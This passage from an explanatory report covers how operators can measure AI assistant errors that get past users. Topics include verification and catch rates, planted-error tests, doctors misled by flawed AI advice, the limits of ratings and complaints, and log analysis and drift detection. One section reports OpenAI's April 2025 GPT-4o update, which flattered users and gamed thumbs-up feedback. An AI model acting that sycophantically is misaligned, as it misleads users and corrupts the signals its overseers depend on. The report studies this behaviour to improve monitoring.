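A year later the company has improved the assistant, and it gives 4,000 wrong answers a week, 1,000 fewer than before. But users have come to trust it and now check only 10% of answers. They check 400 of the wrong ones and recognise 280 as wrong, so 3,720 get past them (3.7% of all answers), which is 820 more than a year earlier.

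Both rates must cover the same kind of check. If the verification rate counts only clicks on cited sources, the formula counts every other error as unnoticed, although some users will have found the mistake through a web search or already known the right answer. The result is therefore an upper limit on uncaught errors.

### When users check the answers they doubt

The formula assumes that users check wrong answers as often as right ones. The number of errors that get past users depends on the share of wrong answers they check, and the overall verification rate is only a proxy for that share.

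Suppose users of the improved assistant still check 10% of all answers, but their checks cover half of the wrong ones. They then check 2,000 wrong answers and recognise 1,400 as wrong, so 2,600 errors get through, compared with 2,900 under the old system. To keep errors at the old level, they would have to check about 39% of the wrong answers, which is about four and a half times the rate at which they would check right ones.

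*The Decision to Verify*, the six-question experiment with 199 people, suggests that users may not choose nearly that well. The chatbot gave each participant three right answers and three wrong ones. Whether an answer was right had no detectable effect on whether people opened web pages, consulted another AI tool or questioned the chatbot further. According to *The Decision to Verify*, the habits of the individual mattered far more, and people who trusted chatbots in general were less likely to look elsewhere. Participants did open web pages more often when they thought a question was hard for the chatbot, but their doubts were a poor guide to its errors. (They rated the difficulty after answering, so conflicting search results may have caused some of the doubt.)

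People who visited a larger number of ordinary web pages were also no more accurate, even on the questions the chatbot got wrong. The researchers think that participants started from the chatbot's answer and accepted a single page that agreed with it. The choice of questions made such pages easy to find, because the wrong answers were common mistakes on the web. For example, bottlenose dolphins were the first animals other than primates to recognise themselves in a mirror, but many pages credit Asian elephants. Users would probably catch a larger share of cruder errors.

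Participants who used a warm version of the chatbot, with emojis and friendly phrases, checked about as often as the others but were more likely to agree with its wrong answers. This result was modest and one of many the researchers tested, and accuracy on those questions was not significantly lower. If the result holds up, a company could lower its users' catch rate by changing the assistant's tone, without any change in the verification rate.

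In a smaller study, *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026) watched 11 doctoral students and five postdoctoral researchers think aloud while using AI tools for their own research. When participants asked for a summary of a paper they knew, they checked the summary if it conflicted with what they remembered. They often accepted summaries of unfamiliar papers without checking, although they were less likely to notice mistakes in those. One participant checked a quotation, found it in the paper, and did not check the next two.

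Six participants noticed inaccuracies but did not correct them. One saw that the tool had named the wrong version of a model and decided that it "amounts to the same thing". That error counts as caught under the definition used here, so the uncaught error rate can be lower than the share of errors that remain in finished work. Six of the 16 researchers, including the one who accepted that error, put off checking until they needed the information for a paper, thesis or other piece of work. A log that stops after 24 hours would miss those checks. Some checks failed because participants searched a source for the tool's wording, but the tool had paraphrased the source.

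### Why a falling verification rate can be a warning

If users check less each month, an operator might reasonably worry. The argument for worrying has five premises:

1. The system still gives wrong answers that matter.
2. Users who don't check a wrong answer usually fail to notice the error.
3. The measured fall reflects less checking. It does not come from a new layout, an influx of new users or a move to kinds of checking that the log misses.
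4. Users are checking fewer of the wrong answers as well as fewer of the right ones.
5. Neither the error rate nor the catch rate has improved enough to compensate.

If all five conditions are true, more errors are getting past users. The first is true of almost any system in wide use. The second holds less well for experts, who can spot some errors in their own field just by reading. Operators can test the third with a randomised layout change and a short user survey.

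The last two premises are the most open to dispute. For the fifth, the formula shows how much accuracy would have to improve. If checking falls from 60% to 10% and the catch rate stays at 70%, the error rate has to fall from 5% to 3.1% to keep uncaught errors at 2.9%. An operator who doesn't know whether accuracy has improved that much should grade more answers.

Waiting for complaints would be a mistake. In the example, users go from recognising 2,100 errors a week to recognising 280. If they report the same share as before, complaints drop by 87% even though more errors get past users.

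### The case for checking less

Checking takes time, and users of a more accurate system find fewer errors in the same amount of time. If 5% of answers are wrong and a check catches 70% of errors, a user finds one error in about 29 checks. If 1% are wrong, it takes about 143. At two minutes per check, the time needed to find one error rises from about an hour to nearly five hours. That is far too long for someone choosing a film, but it may still be worthwhile for a nurse looking up a dose.

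A falling verification rate is therefore compatible with sensible users and with complacent ones. The following measurements would help to decide between the two:

| Measurement | If users are adjusting sensibly | If users are becoming complacent |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate from spot-checks | Falls before checking does, or along with it | Stays level, or falls too little |
| Verification rate by topic | Falls most where answers improved or mistakes are cheap | Falls on high-risk topics too |
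| Share of wrong answers that users check | Holds up better than the overall rate | Falls as fast as the overall rate |
| Catch rate | Stays level | May fall, as people check more carelessly |

The third row is the most informative, and a team can measure it by using the logs to see whether users checked the answers that its graders found wrong. A precise estimate can take weeks of data. If a week's sample contains 20 wrong answers and users checked two of them, the 95% interval for the share of wrong answers that users check runs from 3% to 30%. Ten weeks with the same result, 20 out of 200, narrow it to between 7% and 15%.

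Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how hard the two readings are to separate without such data. It covers Claude Code, an agent that edits files and runs commands for programmers and by default asks them to approve each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is one stretch of work before the agent stops.)

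Anthropic interprets this as people moving from approving every step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, and little is lost if they used to approve steps without reading them. But only 32% of interruptions supplied missing context or corrections. In 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in others the user already had enough help or wanted to take over. If these proportions are the same at every level of experience, users correct or inform the agent in about 3% of turns once they are experienced, up from 1.6%, but nobody counted the errors they missed.

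The experienced users are also an unusual group. The data cover only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time the study appeared in February had averaged about five a day. Many of the beginners will never use the tool that much, and the two groups may have supervised it differently from the start.

Some of Anthropic's other figures support the benign reading. Among its own staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Others are less reassuring. The longest one in a thousand turns of independent work nearly doubled in length between October and January, from under 25 minutes to over 45, though the median stayed at around 45 seconds. There were no jumps when new models came out, as there should have been if people had relaxed only because the models improved.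 Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on complex ones, where mistakes are presumably more likely.

Long use might also make people worse at checking. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025), a study from the MIT Media Lab, tested how well 67 people could judge whether news pictures and their headlines were real or fake, in three sessions over four weeks. In each session they judged some items alone, discussed them with a chatbot that argued for the right answer, and then judged new items alone. Their accuracy was about 21 points higher with the chatbot's help. But their accuracy on the new items fell 15.3 points between week 0 and week 4, almost entirely because they missed more fakes.

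Accuracy at the start of the sessions, before anyone had talked to the chatbot, fell by only 6.8 points, which could be chance. Tiredness or short-term dependence on the chatbot would fit these results better than a lasting loss of skill. No comparison group did the same task without a chatbot, so boredom is another possible cause. The researchers also removed the items that the chatbot misjudged in a trial run, so the study doesn't show how well people catch an AI system's own mistakes.

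### Measuring the catch rate with planted errors

A team can measure the catch rate directly by planting errors. It takes answers that experts have confirmed as correct, alters some of them in a known way, and mixes them into users' ordinary work. Because the team knows where every planted error is, it can count how many of the errors users check and how many they recognise.

Suppose a team plants 100 errors over several weeks. Users check 12 of them and recognise nine. The catch rate is 9/12, or 75%, but with so few checks the interval runs from 47% to 91%. Fortunately, the team can estimate uncaught errors without it. Users recognised nine of the 100 planted errors, so if 5% of the assistant's answers are wrong,

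uncaught error rate = 5% × (1 − 0.09) = 4.6%.

If the 5% is exact, the interval around this figure is only 4.2% to 4.8%. The calculation uses only wrong answers, so it no longer assumes that users check right and wrong answers equally often. It assumes instead that users catch planted errors as often as natural ones.

The number of planted errors that get past users depends on which errors the team plants. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through AI reviewing systems. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30. Seven errors went undetected by every system, and all were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), nearly every system detected more errors as the planted errors became more blatant. The checkers in both studies were AI systems, but people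 probably also find a missing warning harder to notice than a wrong number. A team should therefore plant each type of error, including omissions, in the same proportion as its spot-checks have found.

The test should also include correct answers and count how many of them users reject, because someone who rejects everything catches every error but gets no benefit from the assistant.

### Doctors who received wrong advice

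Most of the recent experiments with professionals involve doctors. In a trial in Pakistan in mid-2025, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases each. All had completed 20 hours of training in how to use AI and judge its output. Half could consult unaltered ChatGPT recommendations, and the other half could consult versions with deliberate errors in three cases. About 70% of participants chose to consult the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician.

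The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the group given unaltered advice and 76.1% in the group given flawed advice on three of its six cases. If the second group did as well as the first on the three cases with sound advice, it was right in only about 62% of the cases with flawed advice.

In a follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a way to direct doctors' attention to doubtful answers. All 72 doctors could consult AI advice on six cases, and the advice contained errors in three of them. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings from three other language models. Their diagnostic reasoning scored 7.6 points higher than that of the other half, with an interval of 1.4 to 13.9. A warning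 like this can reduce uncaught errors even if people don't check more often overall, as long as it makes them check more of the wrong answers.

PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* is the study closest to everyday office work. In it, 20 primary care doctors edited AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages, and four of the drafts contained errors. For each faulty draft, 13 to 15 of the doctors (65% to 75%) failed to fix the error. At that rate, if 5% of an assistant's drafts contained errors, users would send 3.3% to 3.8% of all drafts with the error still there. According to Medical Economics, 19 of the 20 doctors sent at least one faulty reply.

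epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) adds that 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts went out entirely unedited, presumably seven to nine of the 20 copies of each. So for every faulty draft, at least four doctors edited the text and left the error in. A log of edits would have counted them as people who checked. Three-quarters of the participants considered the drafts safe.

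Researchers can also use errors that the AI system makes by itself. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 dermatology doctors to answer questions alone, then look at the answer and sources from an AI system called CORA, and then keep or change their own answer. From the counts in the paper one can work out how they did when CORA was right and when it was wrong:

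| CORA's answer | Decisions | Doctor right before seeing it | Doctor right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 644 | 473 (73%) | 577 (90%) |
| Wrong | 92 | 48 (52%) | 31 (34%) |

The doctors gained a lot overall, from 70.8% to 82.6%. Chanda and colleagues also report that doctors resisted wrong advice 64.6% of the time, which is 31 out of 48. That figure leaves out the 44 decisions in which the doctor was already wrong. An operator who wants to know how many errors get through should count those too, because these users also received a wrong answer. On that basis the doctors ended up with the right answer in only 34% of cases. (A few more may have rejected CORA's answer and chosen a different wrong one.)

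The doctors had to rate CORA's sources, so in some sense they checked nearly every answer. They kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought that no source supported a wrong answer, but in only eight of 23 when they thought that at least one did. Some may have rated a source as supportive because they already found the answer convincing, so the source didn't necessarily change their minds. Still, a company can't assume that users will catch more errors if it persuades more of them to open its sources.

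None of these figures is a reliable catch rate for a working hospital. *Augmentation or erosion?* makes this point about an older experiment, in which the researchers first won radiologists' trust with ten correct suggestions. The suggestions for the next 40 mammograms, supposedly from a new AI product, were wrong in 12 cases. The paper reports that very experienced radiologists' accuracy on those cases fell from 82% to 46%, and inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. The planted errors in these studies affected between 22% and 50% of cases. People who see errors in 5% of answers or fewer are probably less alert, but doctors may take more care with a real patient than with an invented one.

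There is less evidence from real clinics, but it is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial with real patients in which the researchers could not tell from doctors' notes whether a chatbot had prepared the consultation. This is evidence that the doctors were not copying the chatbot's assessments wholesale. But a doctor who usually thinks independently may still miss an occasional error, and comparing notes in bulk would not reveal it.

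### Planting errors without doing harm

The trials with planted errors used fictitious cases, so the errors could not harm patients. In live use, a planted error that nobody catches could. A hospital could reduce this risk by planting errors only in drafts that staff must approve. After approval, the software would hold the draft, reveal the mistake and delete the altered version from the record. A software fault could still send an altered draft to a patient, so errors in doses or emergency advice belong in simulations.

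Staff should know that tests take place, even if they don't know which drafts contain planted errors. Knowing this probably makes them more careful, so the measured catch rate will be somewhat too high. If managers punish individuals for missed errors, people will learn to hunt for planted ones and neglect their other work.

A company can't ethically plant errors in answers to the public, who haven't agreed to it and may act on them. It can instead pay volunteers to work through invented tasks with planted errors, or use the errors its graders find in real answers. If a spot-check turns up 20 wrong answers, the company can contact the people who received them, where it has permission, ask whether they noticed anything wrong, and then give them the correction. Some will claim to have noticed when they hadn't, so it helps to ask what they thought the mistake was.

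## What ratings, complaints and usage logs reveal about errors

Some users report mistakes unprompted by clicking a thumbs-down button, filing a report or complaining to customer support. This is explicit feedback, because the user tells the operator what they think of an answer. Other users leave only implicit feedback, such as rephrasing the question, correcting the assistant in the chat, editing its draft, closing the window or asking for a person. The operator then has to infer what they thought. Both kinds of feedback sometimes suggest an error when the answer was correct.

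| Signal | Usual inference | A case where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-down | The answer was wrong | The answer was right but unwelcome, such as "you can't get a refund" |
| Thumbs-up | The answer was right | The user believed a wrong answer |
| Complaint | The user found a mistake | The user is the one who is mistaken |
| Rephrased question | The answer missed the point | The first question was vague |
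| Correction in the chat | The assistant made a mistake | The user is adding a wish that the question left out |
| Regenerated answer | The first version was bad | The user wants several slogans to choose from |
| Edited draft | The draft contained an error | The user only softened the tone |
| Abandoned conversation | The user gave up | The user got what they came for |
| Handover to a person | The assistant couldn't help | Company rules require a person to approve the request |

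Abandonment is an especially ambiguous sign of error. *TRACE* (2026), which describes a system for finding dissatisfied users in conversations with AI agents, classes an abrupt ending as a high-confidence signal, like a thumbs-down. That signal would work badly for an assistant whose users mostly read one answer and leave. Suppose 1,000 people ask one question each and 50 get a wrong answer. If 60% of those with a right answer and 70% of those with a wrong answer leave without another word, the log contains 605 abrupt endings. Only 35 of them (5.8%) follow an error, barely more than the 5% a reviewer would find by picking conversations at random.

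*Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) sorts the endings of 16,077 public coding-agent logs into eight reasons for disengaging and a ninth category, "Unknown", for endings that could not be attributed to the model.

Abandonment also depends on who the users are. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) counts a coding session that ran into trouble as abandoned only if a model judged it a failure and it produced no code. Novices abandoned 19% of their troubled sessions, and everyone else abandoned 5% to 7%. If novices' share of troubled sessions grew from 10% to 30%, the overall abandonment rate would rise from about 7% to about 10% even if the tool stayed the same.

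Handovers from an assistant to support staff create a similar problem. A closed ticket doesn't always mean that the question was solved, because staff may close it when the user stops replying. *AskALCF* (2026), a study of a support assistant for supercomputer users, concludes that ticket status was an unreliable proxy for the outcome and that the tickets' content was a better basis for follow-up.

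### Why complaints are not an error rate

For a wrong answer to produce a complaint, the user has to check it, recognise the error and then bother to report it. The number of justified complaints per answer is therefore

complaints = error rate × verification rate × catch rate × reporting rate.

In the earlier example, 5% of answers are wrong, and users check 60% of answers and recognise 70% of the errors they check. If they report 10% of those they recognise, the result is

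0.05 × 0.60 × 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.0021, or 2.1 complaints per 1,000 answers.

If checking falls to 10% of answers and nothing else changes, it is

0.05 × 0.10 × 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.00035, or 0.35 complaints per 1,000 answers.

In a week of 100,000 answers, complaints fall from 210 to 35, even though 5,000 answers are wrong in both cases. If the error rate then doubled to 10%, complaints would rise to only 70, a third of the original 210.

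The reporting rate can change just as easily. A company that moves its report button from a menu to the space under every answer may soon receive twice as many complaints. One participant in NIST's workshops expected that users would ignore pop-up surveys or that only unhappy users would answer them. Rao and colleagues also cite research suggesting that people don't report problems if it takes too much work or if they don't know they can.

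The formula leaves out complaints about correct answers. If users wrongly complain about one in 1,000 of the 95,000 correct answers, that adds 95 complaints a week, nearly three times the 35 justified ones.

Complaints are mainly useful as descriptions of faults. A random sample will usually miss a fault that spoils only ten answers in 100,000, but one affected user may describe it precisely enough for the team to find the other affected answers in the logs.

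### Who leaves a rating

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks look more like a survey, since they record both good and bad opinions. But users choose whether to answer. Suppose the assistant receives 300 thumbs-up and 600 thumbs-down clicks on a week's 100,000 answers. Those counts fit very different levels of quality:

| | If 5% of answers disappoint | If 20% of answers disappoint |
|---|---|---|
| Disappointing answers | 5,000 | 20,000 |
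| Share that get a thumbs-down | 12% | 3% |
| Thumbs-down clicks | 600 | 600 |
| Satisfying answers | 95,000 | 80,000 |
| Share that get a thumbs-up | 0.32% | 0.375% |
| Thumbs-up clicks | 300 | 300 |

A third of the ratings are positive in both columns, though users liked 95% of the answers in one and 80% in the other.

*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) reports a real deployment whose quality was 34% according to raw ratings and 83% after a statistical correction. For both figures to be right, dissatisfied users must have rated answers about nine and a half times as often as satisfied ones. That is plausible, but the 83% comes from the researchers' own earlier publication on the correction method, so it doesn't independently confirm that the method works.

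Another test of the method used a public set of answers scored by GPT-4 and simulated users who rate selectively. The raw ratings were off by 25 to 43 percentage points. The corrected ratings were off by 4 to 13 points when the method started from rough assumptions about how often satisfied and dissatisfied users respond, and by 22 to 33 points when it didn't.

Both columns of the table have exactly the same clicks, which suggests that operators can't get the assumptions from the feedback itself. Morandi and Viswanathan think they can, by looking at how often thumbs-up clicks arrive and how far thumbs-down clicks outnumber them. To find out which column is correct, a team would have to grade a random sample, and it would then no longer need the ratings to estimate quality. A team also can't use an estimate that is 4 points off to tell a 5% error rate from a 7% one.

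Ratings work better for comparisons. If the share of thumbs-down clicks on a topic suddenly doubles while users' rating habits stay the same, the topic is worth spot-checking. However, a change in the model's style can affect how users rate both right and wrong answers.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI ran into this problem with an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. The updated model was sycophantic, favouring answers that would please users over honest or sensible ones. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI published a short explanation on 29 April and a longer one on 2 May.

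Training was part of the cause. In reinforcement learning, a model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and the training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from ChatGPT users, and it also included changes to memory and fresher data. OpenAI's earlier explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a more cautious account. Each change had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. User feedback had probably amplified the shift, because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

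The checks before launch gave conflicting results:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline tests on prepared questions | Generally good, but none of the launch tests measured sycophancy |
| Live comparison (A/B test) with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new model, judging by ratings, preferences and usage |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some said that the model "felt" slightly off, though they focused on tone and style and did not flag sycophancy |

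OpenAI launched an update with good metrics because of positive signals from users, despite a few experts' unfavorable impressions. It later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it appeared because it counted thumbs-up clicks among its measures of success, and training had rewarded the model for earning those clicks. A model that had learned to win approval without giving better answers would have passed. Participants in NIST's workshops raised the general problem, known as Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes unreliable once people use it as a target.

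Approval can rise even as answers get worse. Suppose 5% of a model's answers are wrong, and users approve of 80% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones. The overall approval rate is 79%. After an update, 8% of answers are wrong, but a more flattering tone raises approval to 85% for right answers and 80% for wrong ones. The overall rate rises to nearly 85%. OpenAI published no error rates for the two versions of GPT-4o, so outsiders can't tell whether factual accuracy also fell.

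The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI watched early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was misbehaving. User feedback had helped cause the fault and probably also helped expose it. Late that night, engineers changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

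OpenAI can now block a launch over problems with behaviour, including hallucination, deception and personality, even when A/B tests look good. It added sycophancy tests to the launch process. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight, let volunteers try some updates early, give long-term satisfaction more weight in training, and announce even subtle updates with their known limitations.

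### How well reactions in the chat predict errors

Users' messages contain more detail than clicks do. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every user message after the first in 109 real conversations. They looked for praise and four kinds of negative feedback: rephrasing the request, pointing out an error, pointing it out with a correction, and asking for clarification. Later in the conversations, more than half of the messages contained feedback, little of it praise, so the presence of feedback can't be a good warning sign by itself.

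Software also has trouble finding feedback. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o mini label the same conversations. It found only 36% of the messages with feedback, and only 61% of the messages it flagged contained any. At those rates, if users sent 1,000 messages with feedback, it would find about 360 and wrongly flag about 230 others. Newer models can probably do better, but a company that switches to one will see the amount of detected feedback change even if users give the same amount as before.

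Revising the software that diagnoses failures can raise the number it identifies even when the assistant's answers haven't changed. *AskALCF* compares an old and a revised version of its log-analysis software on the same 2,174 assistant turns. The number of turns with an identified type of failure rose from 924 to 1,295, a 40% increase, because the revised version had evidence about document retrieval that the old one lacked.

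Much genuine feedback expresses a user's wishes rather than pointing out an error. A user who asks for a pasta recipe may then say that it should be vegan, which doesn't make the recipe wrong. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) used a model to separate such wishes from problems that would affect anyone who asked the same question. The model put only 47.9% of the negative feedback in the second group. A person who reviewed 165 of the model's decisions agreed with 86% of them.

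Praise is also unreliable evidence of quality. Liu and colleagues noticed that users tended to praise the model when it complied with improper requests, so a company that relied on praise would count some of the model's worst answers as successes.

Users also show no visible reaction to many failures. For *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to label 100,000 English conversations with ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024, and the model flagged failures in 62,557 of them. The user gave no overt sign of a problem in 79% of those and clearly reacted in 12%, while the other 9% were mixed. A monitor that relied on complaints and corrections in the chat would therefore miss most failures.

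The 79% is probably too high as an estimate for wrong answers. "Failure" here includes answering a slightly different question from the one the user meant. The most common type was the "walkaway", an abrupt and unexplained ending, which could also come from a satisfied user. In 63% of the conversations the user sent only one message, so the chat could not show their reaction. In longer conversations, the share of invisible failures was 50%. When Potts and Sudhof had four newer models answer 2,000 of the old questions, failures were much rarer. Most were still invisible, but this was almost inevitable because these were single exchanges with no user to reply.

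Users' reactions contain information that automatic graders miss. Don-Yehiya and colleagues asked two models to improve answers that had drawn negative feedback in real chats. The larger model fixed the problem in 89% of cases when it could read the feedback and 70% when it couldn't. The smaller model did so in 53% and 26% of cases. For the cases where only the version written with feedback fixed the problem, the researchers asked a strong model to choose the better of the two answers. It chose the fixed one in only 34% of cases for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one.

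These percentages are approximate because a model judged whether each problem was fixed, and on real chats its verdicts agreed poorly with a person's (a kappa of 0.24, compared with 0.81 on answers with planted errors). Still, the result gives teams a good reason to send an answer to a human grader when a user has objected to it but the model grader has passed it.

*TRACER* (2026) also found that users' messages add to what a system can detect about itself. Its method uses signs of uncertainty in both the agent's output and the user's messages to predict which runs of an AI agent will fail. The method lost about 70% of its advantage over the best alternative when the user's signals were removed, and about 85% when the agent's were.

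A deployer can test how well a signal identifies errors in its own traffic by checking it against answers that people have already graded. Suppose graders find 20 errors in a random sample of 400 answers, and the log shows that users rephrased their question after eight of the wrong answers and 38 of the 380 right ones. About 17% of the answers that led to rephrasing were wrong (8/46), compared with 5% of all answers. A reviewer who checks only the answers that led to rephrasing will find errors about three and a half times as fast as one who checks answers at random, but will miss the 60% of errors after which users didn't rephrase. Both figures are rough because the sample contains only 20 wrong answers, so the team should add data from later weeks.

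### Analysing logs without reading them

A large chatbot company has millions of conversations to learn from, but many of them contain private details. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how Anthropic uses its own models to find patterns in conversations without staff reading them. The system works in six steps:

1. **Summarise.** A model reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what the user wanted help with, leaving out private details. Software records simple facts, such as the number of messages, directly.
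2. **Cluster.** Software converts each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups summaries with similar numbers.
3. **Withhold small groups.** The system discards any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
4. **Describe.** A model writes a title and a short summary for each remaining group, again without private details.
5. **Audit.** A model checks these descriptions and removes any group whose description still contains private information.
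6. **Aggregate.** The system arranges thousands of groups under broader headings, so analysts can see how large each one is and compare groups by language, length or other attributes.

In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio assigned 94% to the right category. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49. By comparison, a person needs 20 hours to grade 400 answers at three minutes each.

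*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested a local copy of Clio and found that its privacy layers can leak private details and offer no formal guarantee. Anthropic's safety staff also use a version of Clio without the minimum group sizes, and a few of them can trace its results to individual accounts.

Clio's main limitation for monitoring accuracy is that it groups conversations by topic, so a right and a wrong answer to the same tax question would normally end up in the same group. Clio could show that tax questions had tripled before a filing deadline, but not how many of the answers were wrong.

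An analyst could instead have the model answer "Did the assistant make a factual error?" for every conversation. Clio would then be a model grader, with the same faults as any other. Its errors would also be harder to correct for, because measuring its sensitivity requires people to read and grade some of the same conversations, which Clio is designed to avoid.

Anthropic saw a version of this problem when it let three outside research groups use the tool, now called Anthropic Insights, in spring 2026. The results depended on how the researchers worded their questions. Mistakes were hard to catch because nobody could read the conversations, so the groups first tested their questions on public chats. According to Anthropic, some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on real Claude traffic.

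Analysts can check some labels against data that software records automatically. In Anthropic's coding study, more than 90% of the sessions that a model had labelled as creating or changing code contained code changes. But a record of changed lines doesn't show whether the new code works. The study's strictest measure of success also counted users' explicit confirmation as evidence. Managers scored slightly higher than software engineers on this measure, and Anthropic suggests that managers may simply be more likely to say when they get what they asked for.

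Clio can't reliably show what users intended, because its data includes their requests but not their reasons for making them or what they do with the answers elsewhere. Someone who asks the same question three times may be correcting a bad answer or testing the assistant. An outside group at Stanford University found that friction between users and Claude was common and often productive, because it led people to clarify what they wanted. Counting every such exchange as a failure would overstate the number of errors.

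Log analysis is more useful for deciding which answers people should grade. Tamkin and colleagues, for example, compared how often Anthropic's safety filters flagged each group of conversations with a separate model's rating of how worrying the group was. The two measures mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71, but the exceptions revealed weaknesses in the filters, which had been flagging harmless requests for help with CVs. A team could similarly compare a model grader's error flags with users' corrections. If users often correct answers about pensions but the grader rarely flags them, people should grade a random sample.

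Grouping conversations only reveals faults that affect many of them. If analysts can only see groups of at least 50 conversations, a fault that spoils 30 answers a week will either be left out with its group or be hidden in a larger one. Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio can't prove a pattern is absent. For a fault that small, one detailed complaint may be more useful than analyzing the whole week's traffic.

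## Detecting drift and deciding when to raise an alarm

Error rates, verification rates and complaints all vary from week to week, often by chance. An operator has to decide which movements deserve an investigation, and it helps to know what could have changed. The error rate depends on three things:

error rate = Σ (share of request x in the traffic) × (chance that the system's answer to x is not the correct one).

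The mix of requests can change, the system can start to answer the same request differently, and the correct answer can change. Any of these kinds of drift can happen without the others. For example, if a town council moves recycling collections from Thursdays to Tuesdays, an assistant that still tells residents "Thursdays" becomes wrong, even though neither the mix of requests nor its answer has changed.

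- Drift in the requests: after a storm, residents ask three times as many questions about fallen trees, which the assistant often gets wrong. It answers each question as it did before, and collections are still on Thursdays.
- Drift in the answers: the supplier updates the model, and the assistant starts telling some residents that collections are on Tuesdays. Residents ask the same questions as before, and Thursday is still correct.
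- Drift in the correct answers: the council moves collections to Fridays. Residents ask the same questions and the assistant still says Thursday, which is now wrong.

Each kind affects a different measurement:

| | Topic shares in the traffic | Answers to a fixed set of questions | Errors found by grading recent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests change | Move | Stay the same | Rise, fall or stay level |
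| Answers change | Stay the same | Move | Rise, fall or stay level |
| Correct answers change | Stay the same | Stay the same | Usually rise |

Only the last column shows whether users are worse off, and it is the most expensive to measure. Many teams therefore watch the first two columns and hope for a warning there.

### Measuring changes in the requests

To measure drift in the requests, a team sorts the requests from a baseline period and a recent period into the same topics and compares the shares. A common measure is the population stability index, which banks use to check whether new loan applicants resemble earlier ones:

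index = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share).

Suppose an assistant's traffic covers three topics, and their shares move from 50%, 30% and 20% to 40%, 30% and 30%. Then

index = (−0.10 × ln 0.8) + 0 + (0.10 × ln 1.5) = 0.022 + 0.041 = 0.063.

By custom, analysts treat anything below 0.1 as stable, so this shift would raise no alarm. But suppose the assistant gets 2% of answers wrong on the first topic, 4% on the second and 15% on the third. The overall error rate was

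0.5 × 2% + 0.3 × 4% + 0.2 × 15% = 5.2%,

and it is now

0.4 × 2% + 0.3 × 4% + 0.3 × 15% = 6.5%.

In a week of 100,000 answers, users receive 1,300 more wrong ones. The index doesn't show this because it counts a shift toward the riskiest topic the same as a shift toward any other. A team that knows its error rate for each topic can detect the change better by multiplying each topic's new share by its error rate, as above, and tracking the total.

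The index can also be large when the error rate hasn't changed. If the shares had moved to 10%, 77% and 13%, the index would be 1.12, more than eleven times the threshold, but the error rate would still be 5.2%. This is because the second topic would have gained share from both the topic with the lowest error rate and the one with the highest.

People's impressions of how much the inputs have changed are a poor guide to whether a model will stay accurate. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, trained a network to read clean handwritten digits and then gave it distorted ones. Some distortions that a person would notice immediately, such as blur or a zigzag line across the digit, did not consistently harm its accuracy. Only shifting the digit within the image did, although that is arguably the least troublesome distortion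 for a human reader. In a second test, on photographs with added fog, only the thickest of three levels was consistently harmful.

Topic shares are also a coarse measure, because tax questions could become harder while their share of the traffic stays the same. Software can compare the wording or meaning of requests instead, but it will find some difference between almost any two weeks. With 100,000 requests in each period, even a rise in a topic's share from 50% to 50.5% is statistically significant. A team should therefore use the size of a shift and the topics involved to choose which answers to grade.

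### Measuring changes in the answers

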